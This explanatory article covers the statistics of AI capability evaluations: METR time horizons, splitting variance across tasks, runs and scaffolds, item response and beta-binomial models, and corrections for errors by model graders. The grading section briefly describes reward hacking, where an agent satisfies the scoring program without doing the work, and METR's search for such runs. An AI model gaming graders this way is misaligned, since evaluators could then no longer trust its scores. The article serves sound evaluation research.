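# Estimating AI system capabilities from noisy, multi-stage evaluations

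## What does an evaluation pipeline measure, and where does noise enter?

An AI evaluation tests how well an AI system does a kind of work. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks (a benchmark), grade its attempts, and combine the grades into a score, such as the percentage of tasks solved. Many AI developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on what their systems can do, and forecasters extrapolate from past scores. Both groups treat scores as evidence of underlying capability.

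An evaluation pipeline is meant to measure capability, which nobody can observe directly. An evaluator has to infer it from behaviour, much as an examiner infers a pupil's grasp of algebra from twenty answers. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, that anyone who reads a score as capability has already assumed a theory of what being capable means, usually without writing it down. A workable definition of capability is the probability that a system will succeed at a stated kind of task under stated conditions. Both the kind of task and the conditions are part of what is being measured, so a model given better tools or a larger computing budget has a different capability in this sense.

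### From a list of tasks to a trend

An evaluation pipeline turns tasks into a published number through a chain of stages, each of which uses the output of an earlier one. The evaluations run by METR, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, California, include every stage. METR reports a time horizon for each system, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the system would complete with a given probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original method.

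Evaluators first choose the tasks. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170, from decisions that take a person a second or two, such as picking out the file most likely to hold a password, to software projects that take a working day or more. For each task, the evaluators record instructions, starting files and a scoring rule. The tasks imperfectly represent a much larger body of software and research work. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. Systems did worse on the "messier" tasks, which are closer to ordinary jobs. Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that tasks this contrived provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. But Kwa and colleagues found similar trends over time on the messier and cleaner tasks, so the objection applies more to the level of a time horizon than to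 its growth.

METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a rating of 60 minutes (the cube root of their product). In the original study, people made 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and the ratings used only the 286 that succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers used their own estimates instead. Leaving out failed attempts makes the ratings too short, especially for long tasks, where people often failed more than half the time. But the contractors' lack of context makes the ratings too long if the comparison is with someone who knows the job. On a few issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

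A model needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. METR chooses the scaffold using a small, separate set of development tasks before moving to the test tasks. Everything evaluators record after that reflects both the model and the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold shifted one model's success rate by 0.267 on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Luck could account for a good part of that shift, since single-trial noise was about 0.133 and each task was attempted only once. Whether a scaffold effect counts as error depends on the purpose of the evaluation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) treats a good match between model and scaffold as signal for a buyer choosing a complete system, but as error for a researcher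 ranking models.

The next stage is the runs, each of which is one attempt by a system at one task. Kwa and colleagues made about eight per task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR tracks its results, gives six as the later practice, with each run limited in time and in the amount of text the model may process. The runs are a sample of the indefinitely many attempts the system could make. Their results differ because a model picks its words partly at random. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six pairings of model and scaffold ten times each on 500 coding tasks, at two settings of the randomness. The best and worst of ten passes under identical settings were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. The variation persisted even at the setting that should make a model deterministic, because numerical details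 of the software that serves the model still differ from run to run.

A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, marks each run. METR uses programs, and converts continuous scores to a pass or a fail using a threshold based on human performance. A pass is meant to show that the system did the task, but an agent sometimes satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, which evaluators call a reward hack. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious ones and correct the marks. Faulty answer keys can also cause correct work to fail. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports errors of this kind in τ-bench.

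METR computes one score per system from the marks and the human times. It fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success, which is high for short tasks and low for long ones. The score, called the time horizon, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Estimating it requires tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so the results gave little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

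The last stage fits a trend to the scores of many systems. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025. The points share errors. For example, if the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for machines given their length, every system's horizon comes out too high. Kwa and colleagues therefore place more trust in the slope than in any single system's horizon.

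### Random error, bias and two estimands

Random error varies from one run to the next, so it averages out over many runs, but bias remains because it shifts results in the same direction each time. Luck in a single run is random error. A faulty answer key produces bias because it fails the same correct solution on every run.

Whether an error is random or systematic depends on what is repeated. Jo and Wilson observe that a benchmark normally contains each question in one hand-written wording, although models are sensitive to wording. The effect might average to zero over many wordings, but in a benchmark with a single wording it is a constant shift that extra runs do not change.

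The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its random error, or roughly how far the estimate would move if someone repeated the whole procedure. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate gives a 95% interval. If its assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. Neither the standard error nor the interval accounts for bias.

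To compute a standard error one has to say what a repetition would consist of, and that follows from the estimand, the exact quantity that an analysis sets out to estimate. Suppose the estimand is success on the fixed tasks of a benchmark. A repetition then means new runs on the same tasks. If the estimand is success on the wider population of tasks for which the benchmark stands, a repetition means new tasks as well. (NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, uses the names "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".)

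The same data give these estimands very different intervals. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An invented benchmark might have 90 tasks split exactly into these thirds, with six runs per task and a 50% chance of success on each run of a mixed task. Its expected score is 50% under each estimand.

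For the fixed tasks, only the 30 mixed ones contribute random error. A single run on such a task has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the variance of the overall score is

30 × (0.25 / 6) / 90² ≈ 0.00015.

The standard error is the square root, 0.012, and the 95% interval runs from 47.6% to 52.4%.

For the wider population, the 90 tasks are themselves a sample, and another sample would have contained other proportions of easy and hopeless tasks. The chances of success, which are 0, ½ and 1 in equal shares, have a variance of about 0.167 between tasks. The runs add an average of 0.014 per task. The variance of the score is therefore

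(0.167 + 0.014) / 90 ≈ 0.0020,

which makes the standard error 0.045 and the interval 41.2% to 58.8%. That is more than three times as wide, from the same 540 marks. Unlimited runs would shrink the interval for the fixed tasks to a point, yet would leave the other at about 8.4 percentage points either side. Only more tasks can narrow it further.

Even the wide interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats the tasks as independent draws. Benchmarks often contain groups of similar tasks, on which a system tends to succeed or fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for such groups in two popular evaluations could make the standard errors over three times larger.

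### Likelihood, priors and item response models

A statistical model of the individual runs can account for task difficulty, whereas an average ignores it and gives every task the same weight. Fitting such a model starts with the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown quantity. If a system passes four of six runs on a task, and its chance of success is p, the likelihood is p⁴(1 − p)², up to a constant. This expression equals 0.022 at p = 2/3 and 0.016 at p = 1/2, so the data mildly favour 2/3.

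Bayesian analysis adds a prior, a distribution describing what the analyst considered plausible before seeing the data. The posterior describes what is plausible after seeing the data, and is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, rescaled to total one. With a prior spread evenly from 0 to 1, the posterior mean in this example is 5/8, or 0.625, slightly closer to one half than the raw rate of 0.667.

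Evaluations have many unknowns of the same kind, such as the difficulties of 170 tasks. Analysts can treat each one as a random effect, a draw from a common distribution whose spread they estimate together with the other unknowns. Hardy and colleagues do this for models, tasks and scaffolds, with a normal distribution for each kind. Treating tasks as draws also specifies mathematically what the wider population of tasks is assumed to be.

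Item response models, which psychologists developed for human tests, connect these unknowns to the marks. The simplest is the one-parameter or Rasch model:

P(success) = logistic(ability − difficulty), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A system whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. With an ability of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.5, the chance is logistic(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination for each task, which governs how sharply success depends on the gap:

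P(success) = logistic(discrimination × (ability − difficulty)).

For the same system and task, a discrimination of 2 raises the chance to 0.88 and a discrimination of 0.5 lowers it to 0.62.

The formulas use only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Analysts therefore have to fix the zero by convention. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) makes the general point that the scale of a latent factor is arbitrary. Analysts also can't infer a task's difficulty from its failure rate alone. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) explains that the failure rate depends on which systems attempted the task as well, so a task looks hard if only weak systems have tried it.

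The choice of statistical model changes what ability means. The Rasch model assigns the same ability to two systems that solve the same number of tasks from the same set. Jo and Wilson note that the two-parameter model may assign them different abilities, because it gives more weight to success on highly discriminating tasks.

### Fitting the stages together or in turn

METR's curve belongs to this family, with a twist: difficulty is the logarithm of human time, and METR settles it before looking at any system's runs. Ordinary item response analysis estimates difficulties and abilities at the same time. The contrast is easiest to see with two stages, one in which people's times carry information about difficulty and one in which systems' marks carry information about both difficulty and ability. The combined likelihood is a product:

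P(times | difficulties) × P(marks | abilities, difficulties).

A joint fit estimates all the unknowns from the whole product. A sequential fit first estimates the difficulties from the times alone, then uses them in the second factor to estimate the abilities. It may use a single best value for each difficulty or the full range of plausible values, but either way, the marks do not affect the difficulty estimates.

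Suppose we estimate a task's difficulty from human times as 0, with a standard error of 1. A system whose ability other tasks have established as 0 fails all six of its runs on this task. The sequential fit keeps the difficulty at 0, so the predicted chance of success stays at one half. The joint fit uses both the human times and the failures, which raises the most probable difficulty to about 1.3 and lowers the predicted chance of success to roughly one in five.

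The joint fit corrects a bad rating if the person who set the time knew a shortcut, but it distorts a good rating if the scoring program was broken, because it treats the grading fault as difficulty. A sequential fit protects the rating in that case, but the false failures lower a system's estimated ability wherever that ability is still uncertain. Kwa and colleagues mention that their sequential method has another advantage, which is that one system's horizon does not depend on how other systems performed.

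The analyst of such a chain must therefore decide whether to fit its stages jointly or in sequence, and how to model the noise. A laboratory balance comes with a calibration that gives the size and form of its errors, which the analyst can put straight into the model. Human timings and automated graders rarely come with this information, so the analyst must either estimate their errors from the evaluation's own data or assume a form for them and justify that assumption.

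## How much noise comes from the tasks, the runs and the setup?

In the invented 90-task benchmark above, random error came from the choice of tasks and from luck in the runs. A general formula gives the size of each error for any benchmark, and so shows how much extra runs can help. The formula leaves out the variation added by the setup, meaning the scaffold and other test conditions.

### The variance of a mean score

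Suppose a benchmark's n tasks are drawn independently from a wider population, and a system attempts each task K times. Let p be the system's chance of success on a given task. Across the population, p has mean μ, the capability to be estimated, and variance B, the between-task variance. Each run is scored 1 or 0, so its score varies randomly around p with variance p(1 − p). The within-task variance, W, is the average of p(1 − p) over all tasks in the population.

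Averaging the K runs of one task divides the variance due to luck by K. It does nothing to the gap between p and μ, because an unusually hard task is just as hard on every run. The average mark on one task therefore has a variance of B + W/K around μ, and averaging over n independent tasks divides this by n:

variance of the score = B/n + W/(nK).

When each run is marked pass or fail, B + W = μ(1 − μ), where B is the variance between tasks, W is the average variance between runs of the same task, and μ is the mean success rate. The success rate therefore determines the sum of B and W, but estimating each one separately requires repeated runs of the same tasks.

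*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports enough data to work out the split for several current models. It has 100 everyday tasks for an AI assistant, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Each of 12 models ran in five scaffolds (which the paper calls harnesses) at three levels of reasoning effort, with three runs of each task in each setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of runs. It passed at least one of three runs 75.1% of the time, and all three 48.8% of the time.

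The variances below are a calculation from those three rates, not figures that Koc and colleagues report. If runs are independent, the chance of three successes is p³ and the chance of three failures is (1 − p)³. The average of p³ is therefore 0.488, and the average of (1 − p)³ is 1 − 0.751 = 0.249. Since (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p + 3p² − p³,

0.249 = 1 − 3 × 0.625 + 3 × (average of p²) − 0.488,

which makes the average of p² about 0.537. Subtracting 0.625² gives B ≈ 0.147, and 0.625 − 0.537 gives W ≈ 0.088.

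For 100 such tasks with three runs each, the variance of the score is 0.147/100 + 0.088/300 ≈ 0.00176, and the standard error is 4.2 percentage points. An analyst who treated the 300 runs as independent would get a variance of 0.234/300 ≈ 0.00078 and a standard error of 2.8 points. Their 95% interval would extend 5.5 points either side of the score instead of the correct 8.2.

Koc and colleagues computed the three-run rates separately for every combination of task, scaffold and effort level, then averaged them. The 0.147 is therefore a variance between combinations, not only between tasks. This hardly matters for an evaluation in a single setting, because Astra's average scores in its 15 settings have a variance of only about 0.002. It matters more for the published 62.5%, which averages 45 runs on each task. The standard error of that figure would be about 3.9 points if Astra's chance of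 success on each task were the same in every setting, and about 1.1 points if its chances in different settings were unrelated. The published averages don't show where the standard error falls between these limits.

Other numbers from the same study provide a check on W. One pass through the tasks in one scaffold, at all three effort levels, contains 300 runs, so luck should make the scores of different passes vary with a standard deviation of √(0.088/300), or 1.7 points. Koc and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.3 to 2.5 points for Astra's five scaffolds, and the root mean square of these is also 1.7 points. Luck here includes some inconsistency in the grader, which was another model for 90 of the 100 tasks.

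### Why repeated runs stop helping

Two runs of the same task share its difficulty, so their results are correlated. The correlation, ρ, equals B/(B + W), or 0.63 for Astra. The nK runs are worth only

nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Astra's 300 runs are worth about 133, and unlimited runs of the same 100 tasks would be worth no more than 160. The standard error falls from 4.8 points with one run per task to 4.2 with three and 3.9 with ten, and can't go below 3.8. Three hundred different tasks with one run each would bring it to 2.8.

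How quickly extra runs per task stop helping depends on how much of the variance comes from luck and how much from differences between tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example in which the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so luck makes up two thirds of the variance of a single run. Six runs per task then cut the variance of the score by five ninths compared with a single run per task. Because runs of the same task are not independent, the paper recommends averaging each task's runs first, then computing the standard error from the n task averages.

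Some evaluators repeat the whole benchmark and report the standard deviation between passes, which includes W but not B. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, averaged 34.4% on 500 tasks in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. This implies that W is 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11, about half of the total variance of 0.226. Including the choice of tasks raises the standard error of one pass to 2.1 points. For Devstral 2, which averaged 63.5% in another scaffold with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, W is only about a quarter of the total. These shares are rough because each standard deviation comes from ten passes.

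Extra runs are much more useful for comparing two systems on the same tasks. If the same tasks are hard for both, most of the between-task variance cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose two systems each have Astra's variances, and their chances of success correlate at 0.9 across tasks. The between-task variance of the difference is 2 × 0.147 × 0.1 ≈ 0.029, while the within-task variance is 2 × 0.088 ≈ 0.175. On 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference falls from 4.5 points with one run per task to 3.0 with three runs and 2.2 with ten.

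*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found, across many pairs of models and benchmarks, that run noise usually exceeds task noise when two models are compared question by question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding questions, the smallest difference that could be detected between two typical models was about 11 points when the comparison ignored this pairing. Pairing the questions and averaging many answers to each lowered that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. The same benchmark may therefore separate two systems well while leaving the level of each quite uncertain.

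### When tasks come in groups

Tasks can be correlated in the same way as runs. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of each school mathematics question from a template. When m problems come from each source, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known in survey statistics as the design effect, where ρ is the correlation between problems from the same source. Here ρ was about 0.74. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten each. Intervals that ignored the templates were no wider in the second case, and they contained the true score only 51% of the time instead of 95%.

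The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, come from 12 code repositories. Tasks from the same repository are much less alike, with a typical ρ of 0.034, but forty tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much precision as 26 chosen at random. Evaluators can estimate this loss of precision in advance. Qiu predicted it from the public results of ten earlier systems, and for designs with two or more repositories, the prediction for a typical new system was within 3% of the measured standard deviation. The prediction was less accurate for individual systems, whose values of ρ varied widely.

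Earlier results are especially useful when the new evaluation has few sources. A common alternative is to resample whole repositories from the evaluation's own data and see how much the score changes. Qiu found that when the tasks came from two repositories, nominal 95% intervals built this way contained the true score 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because there was nothing to resample.

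### Overdispersion and the beta-binomial model

An item response model predicts one probability of success for each system on each task. If that probability is right and the runs are independent, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. Real counts often vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. One cause is that systems do better or worse on particular tasks than a single ability for the system and a single difficulty for the task would predict. Another is that runs share a disturbance, such as a server fault during one batch.

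The beta-binomial model allows for this extra variation. For each pairing, it draws the actual chance of success from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The mean of the distribution, m, is the chance that the item response model predicts. A concentration parameter, κ, governs how closely actual chances cluster around m. The number of successes in K runs then has variance

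K × m(1 − m) × [1 + (K − 1)/(κ + 1)].

The part before the square brackets is the binomial variance, and when κ is very large the two models give nearly the same results. With m = 0.5 and six runs, the binomial model gives a 3% chance that all the runs have the same result. With κ = 2, every count from zero to six is equally likely, so the chance is 29%. GPT-5's results on METR's longer tasks were more extreme than this, since it usually succeeded in every run of a task or failed in every run.

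Astra's results on ShellBench fit the same pattern. A beta distribution with mean 0.625 and κ ≈ 0.6 has the variance calculated above. It predicts at least one success in three runs 75.4% of the time and three successes 49.1% of the time, both within half a percentage point of the published rates. Most of its mass is near 0 and 1, so on most tasks Astra succeeds either nearly always or hardly ever.

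Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026), added a beta-binomial component with a single κ to a Rasch model. They applied it to results from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The extended model fitted both sets of results markedly better than the binomial version. It ranked the agents almost identically (the correlation between the two orderings was at least 0.995), but it showed that standard methods substantially understate the uncertainty. This matters most when judging whether a small gap between two agents' scores is larger than chance.

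*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws, provides a second case. It compares statistical models by expected log predictive density, which measures how well a model predicts data left out of the fit. The beta-binomial Rasch model scored 155 units higher than the binomial one, with a standard error of 21. Giving each flaw its own discrimination parameter brought no improvement, so unequal discrimination was not a good substitute for overdispersion in these data.

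### Intervals for small benchmarks

Calculating a confidence interval requires an assumption about the shape of the error distribution as well as an estimate of its size. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values are approximately normally distributed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Evan Miller of Anthropic, recommended this method in 2024, when most published scores had no error bars. Miller's argument assumed a large number of questions, but benchmarks of difficult professional or agentic work often have fewer than a hundred.

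On small benchmarks, the normal approximation can give absurd intervals. If a system passes 20 of 20 tasks, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it passes 19, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. A system with a true success rate of 90% passes all 20 tasks about 12% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured how often confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) fail on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method estimates the standard error from the same answers as the score, so a lucky run of successes also makes the result look more precise.

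The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating a standard error from each possible true rate and including the rate if the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors. For 20 passes out of 20 it gives 84% to 100%, and for 19 out of 20 it gives 76% to 99%. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior is almost the same for 20 out of 20. Bowyer and colleagues found that both methods had close to the right coverage.

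These simple intervals assume independent marks, so they suit one run on each of n unrelated tasks. Treating all nK runs as independent would bring back the false precision described above. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions and found that the usual correction for grouping failed when there was little data. A hierarchical model can handle repeated runs, grouped questions and small datasets together.

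### Adding the setup: generalizability theory

B and W describe one system in one setting. An evaluator who wants to know about the underlying model also has to consider other scaffolds. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological and educational tests, extends the division of variance to any number of such conditions. It estimates a variance for models, tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks, and each interaction between them. A model–scaffold interaction, for example, is how much better or worse a model does in a scaffold than the averages for both would suggest.

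Which variances count as error depends on the claim. A hard set of tasks lowers every model's score, so it distorts an absolute score but not a ranking of models that attempted the same tasks. Interactions distort rankings because they help some models more than others. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with n tasks and s scaffolds, Hardy and colleagues define reliability as

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(ns)],

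where V stands for variance. A reliability of 1 means that the observed differences between models are all lasting ones, and 0 means that none are. V(rest) combines the three-way interaction with luck, because the data contained too few repeated runs to separate them.

Hardy and colleagues applied this to 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks. Most runs came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection from Princeton University that covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Within those nine benchmarks, rankings of complete systems (fixed pairings of a model and a scaffold) had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. A leaderboard can therefore show which system performs best without showing whether its model is the reason.

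More tasks would not have closed the gap, because V(model × scaffold)/s does not shrink as n grows. Even unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of any model ranking by less than 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test with 300 tasks, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues estimate the agreement between rankings from different scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web at 0.15, where 1 is perfect, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

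ShellBench seems to suggest the opposite. Among the 11 models that Koc and colleagues ran in all five scaffolds, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variance in average scores, the scaffold for 0.4%, and their interaction, including leftover noise, for 4.0%. But these shares depend on how much the models differ, and these models scored from 19% to 62%. Among the five best, the model's share fell to 66%, while the scaffold's rose to 17% and the interaction's to about 18%. Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in one scaffold and lost to it by 7.6 in another. The scaffold therefore matters most when comparing leading models, which is often the comparison of interest. Hardy and colleagues give the same warning about their own figures, noting that reliability is lower when models are closely matched, however good the benchmark is.

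Other parts of the setup can matter as much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 30% of ShellBench runs at its lowest effort level and 49% at its highest. Effort is one of the conditions that define a capability, so evaluators should state the effort level with an estimate or report one result for each level.

### What a fixed budget buys

For one system's score in one setting, the choice is between more tasks and more runs. If suitable tasks already exist, the variance formula favours one run on each of as many tasks as possible. If evaluators have to write the tasks, repeated runs are a way to get more out of each one. The number of runs per task that minimises the variance for a given total cost is

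K = √[(W/B) × (cost of preparing a task / cost of a run)].

If preparing a task costs as much as 50 runs, the ideal number of runs per task with Astra's variances is √(0.6 × 50) ≈ 5.5, so five or six. The ideal number is lower if evaluators can spread the cost of writing tasks over many systems.

Rankings of models across different kinds of work also depend on the number of scaffolds and benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of taking them all from one, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. An invented set of variances that reproduces both figures shows how the options compare. Set V(model) to 1, and let the error variance for b benchmarks, n tasks in each, s scaffolds and K runs be

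0.8/b + 0.3/s + 0.5/(bs) + 4/(bn) + 2/(bns) + 3/(bnsK).

In order, the terms represent the model's interactions with benchmarks, with scaffolds, with benchmarks and scaffolds together, with tasks, and with tasks and scaffolds together. The last term represents luck. Suppose an evaluator has run each model once on each of 100 tasks from one benchmark, in each of two scaffolds, and can now do twice as many runs.

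| Design | Runs per model | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 200 | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Two runs of each task | 400 | 1.26 | 0.44 |
| 200 tasks | 400 | 1.23 | 0.45 |
| Four scaffolds | 400 | 1.05 | 0.49 |
| A second benchmark of 100 tasks | 400 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Splitting the original 100 tasks evenly between two benchmarks would give 0.57 with no extra runs. The figure for four scaffolds is the least certain, because other variances that fit the published results would raise or lower it. The calculation also leaves out the work of setting up a new benchmark or scaffold, and assumes that each new benchmark is as informative as the old one.

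Hardy and colleagues estimated that the full leaderboard costs more than $47,000 and that a balanced design of similar reliability would cost about $19,000. A reliability of 0.71 would require about 14 tasks from each of the nine benchmarks and cost $8,144. The team's model estimates matched the rankings on four outside benchmarks better than simple average scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46. But three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and in all four the uncertainty interval for the improvement included zero.

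A company that has already chosen its model and scaffold should instead spend the same money on more tasks of the kind it wants done, because testing extra scaffolds would give it no useful information.

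## How should errors by automated graders be corrected?

Adding tasks or runs doesn't remove the bias that a grader's mistakes introduce into a score. Evaluators who use a judge (a model that grades other models' work) can correct the score if they know how often the judge is wrong, which they usually learn by having people grade some of the same runs.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the Rogan–Gladen correction

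Two numbers describe the accuracy of a pass-or-fail grader. Sensitivity, Se, is the probability that it passes a run that truly succeeded. Specificity, Sp, is the probability that it fails a run that truly failed. If μ is the true success rate, the judge rightly passes a share μ × Se of all runs and wrongly passes a share (1 − μ)(1 − Sp). The observed pass rate, r, is the sum of these:

r = μ × Se + (1 − μ)(1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × μ.

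Solving for μ gives the corrected estimate:

μ = (r + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, called Youden's J, equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose marks carry no information because it passes good and bad runs at the same rate.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 has a J of 0.85. With this judge, a system with a true success rate of 0.30 gets a pass rate of 0.285 + 0.07 = 0.355, and one with a true rate of 0.60 gets 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61. The gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.255, which is 0.85 times its true size. The weaker system gains more because it has more failures that the judge can pass by mistake. The pass rate is too high for any true rate below two thirds and too low for any above it. The correction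 recovers both true rates, since (0.355 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.30 and (0.61 − 0.10)/0.85 = 0.60.

### What the calibration set adds to the interval

In practice, evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of runs that both a person and the judge have marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected score:

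[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − μ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/h₀ + μ² × Se(1 − Se)/h₁ ] / J².

Here n is the number of runs that only the judge marked, and h₀ and h₁ are the numbers of failures and successes in the calibration set. Dividing by J² means that a weak judge inflates every source of error.

Suppose a system with a true success rate of 30% makes one run on each of 1,200 unrelated tasks. A person marks 200 of the runs, chosen at random, and finds 60 successes and 140 failures. The judge above marks all 1,200 and passes 35.5% of the other 1,000. An interval that ignores the judge's errors runs from 32.5% to 38.5% and excludes the true rate. If the evaluators knew the judge's error rates exactly, the corrected interval would be 30% plus or minus 3.5 points. Estimating those rates from the 200 runs marked by the person widens it to plus or minus 5.7 points, and sampling error in those 200 runs accounts for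 63% of the variance.

Lee and colleagues tested their interval, which includes small adjustments for limited data, by simulating a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. They used 1,000 judged items, 200 calibration items and 21 true success rates from 0 to 1. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals from the judge's raw marks almost never contained it, except at a few success rates where false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out.

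### Prediction-powered inference

An alternative method skips sensitivity and specificity and estimates the judge's average error directly. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average mark over the large set of runs, then adds the average difference between the human mark and the judge's mark in the labelled subset:

estimate = r + average of (human mark − judge's mark).

In the example, the person passes 30% of the labelled runs and the judge passes 35.5%, so the adjustment is −5.5 points and the estimate is 30%. The variance is

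r(1 − r)/n + [ μ(1 − Se) + (1 − μ)(1 − Sp) − (μ − r)² ] / h,

where h is the number of labelled runs. The part in square brackets is the variance of the difference between the two marks, which is small if the judge and the person usually agree.

A tuned version, often called PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = human average on labelled runs + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled runs − judge's average on labelled runs).

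Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 discards the judge. The best value is the share of runs without human labels, n/(n + h), times the covariance of the human and judge's marks divided by the variance of the judge's marks. In the example it is 0.65. The variance then becomes

μ(1 − μ)/h × [ 1 − c² × n/(n + h) ],

where c is the correlation between human and judge's marks. The first factor is the variance from human marks alone, so in large samples a tuned estimate is never worse than ignoring the judge.

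| Method, for the same 1,200 runs | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | 35.5% | ± 3.0 points |
| Human marks on 200 runs, no judge | 30% | ± 6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 30% | ± 5.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 30% | ± 5.0 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 30% | ± 4.3 points |

The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider because the method uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the direct evidence that 60 of the 200 labelled runs succeeded. In large samples, the tuned estimate has the same variance as the best weighted average of the Rogan–Gladen and human-only estimates.

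### When each method wins

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that this ordering holds whenever the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs under evaluation. Plain prediction-powered inference has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. For pass-or-fail marks, tuning lowers the variance to the minimum any standard estimator can reach. Fitting the success rate, sensitivity and specificity together by maximum likelihood reaches the same minimum, so modelling the judge's error rates is not inherently inefficient.

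The team simulated sets of 2,000 items, with human labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of them and judges whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. All the corrected methods had coverage close to the nominal 90%, except that Rogan–Gladen intervals tended to be too wide when labels were scarce. The tuned intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than the plain prediction-powered ones. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

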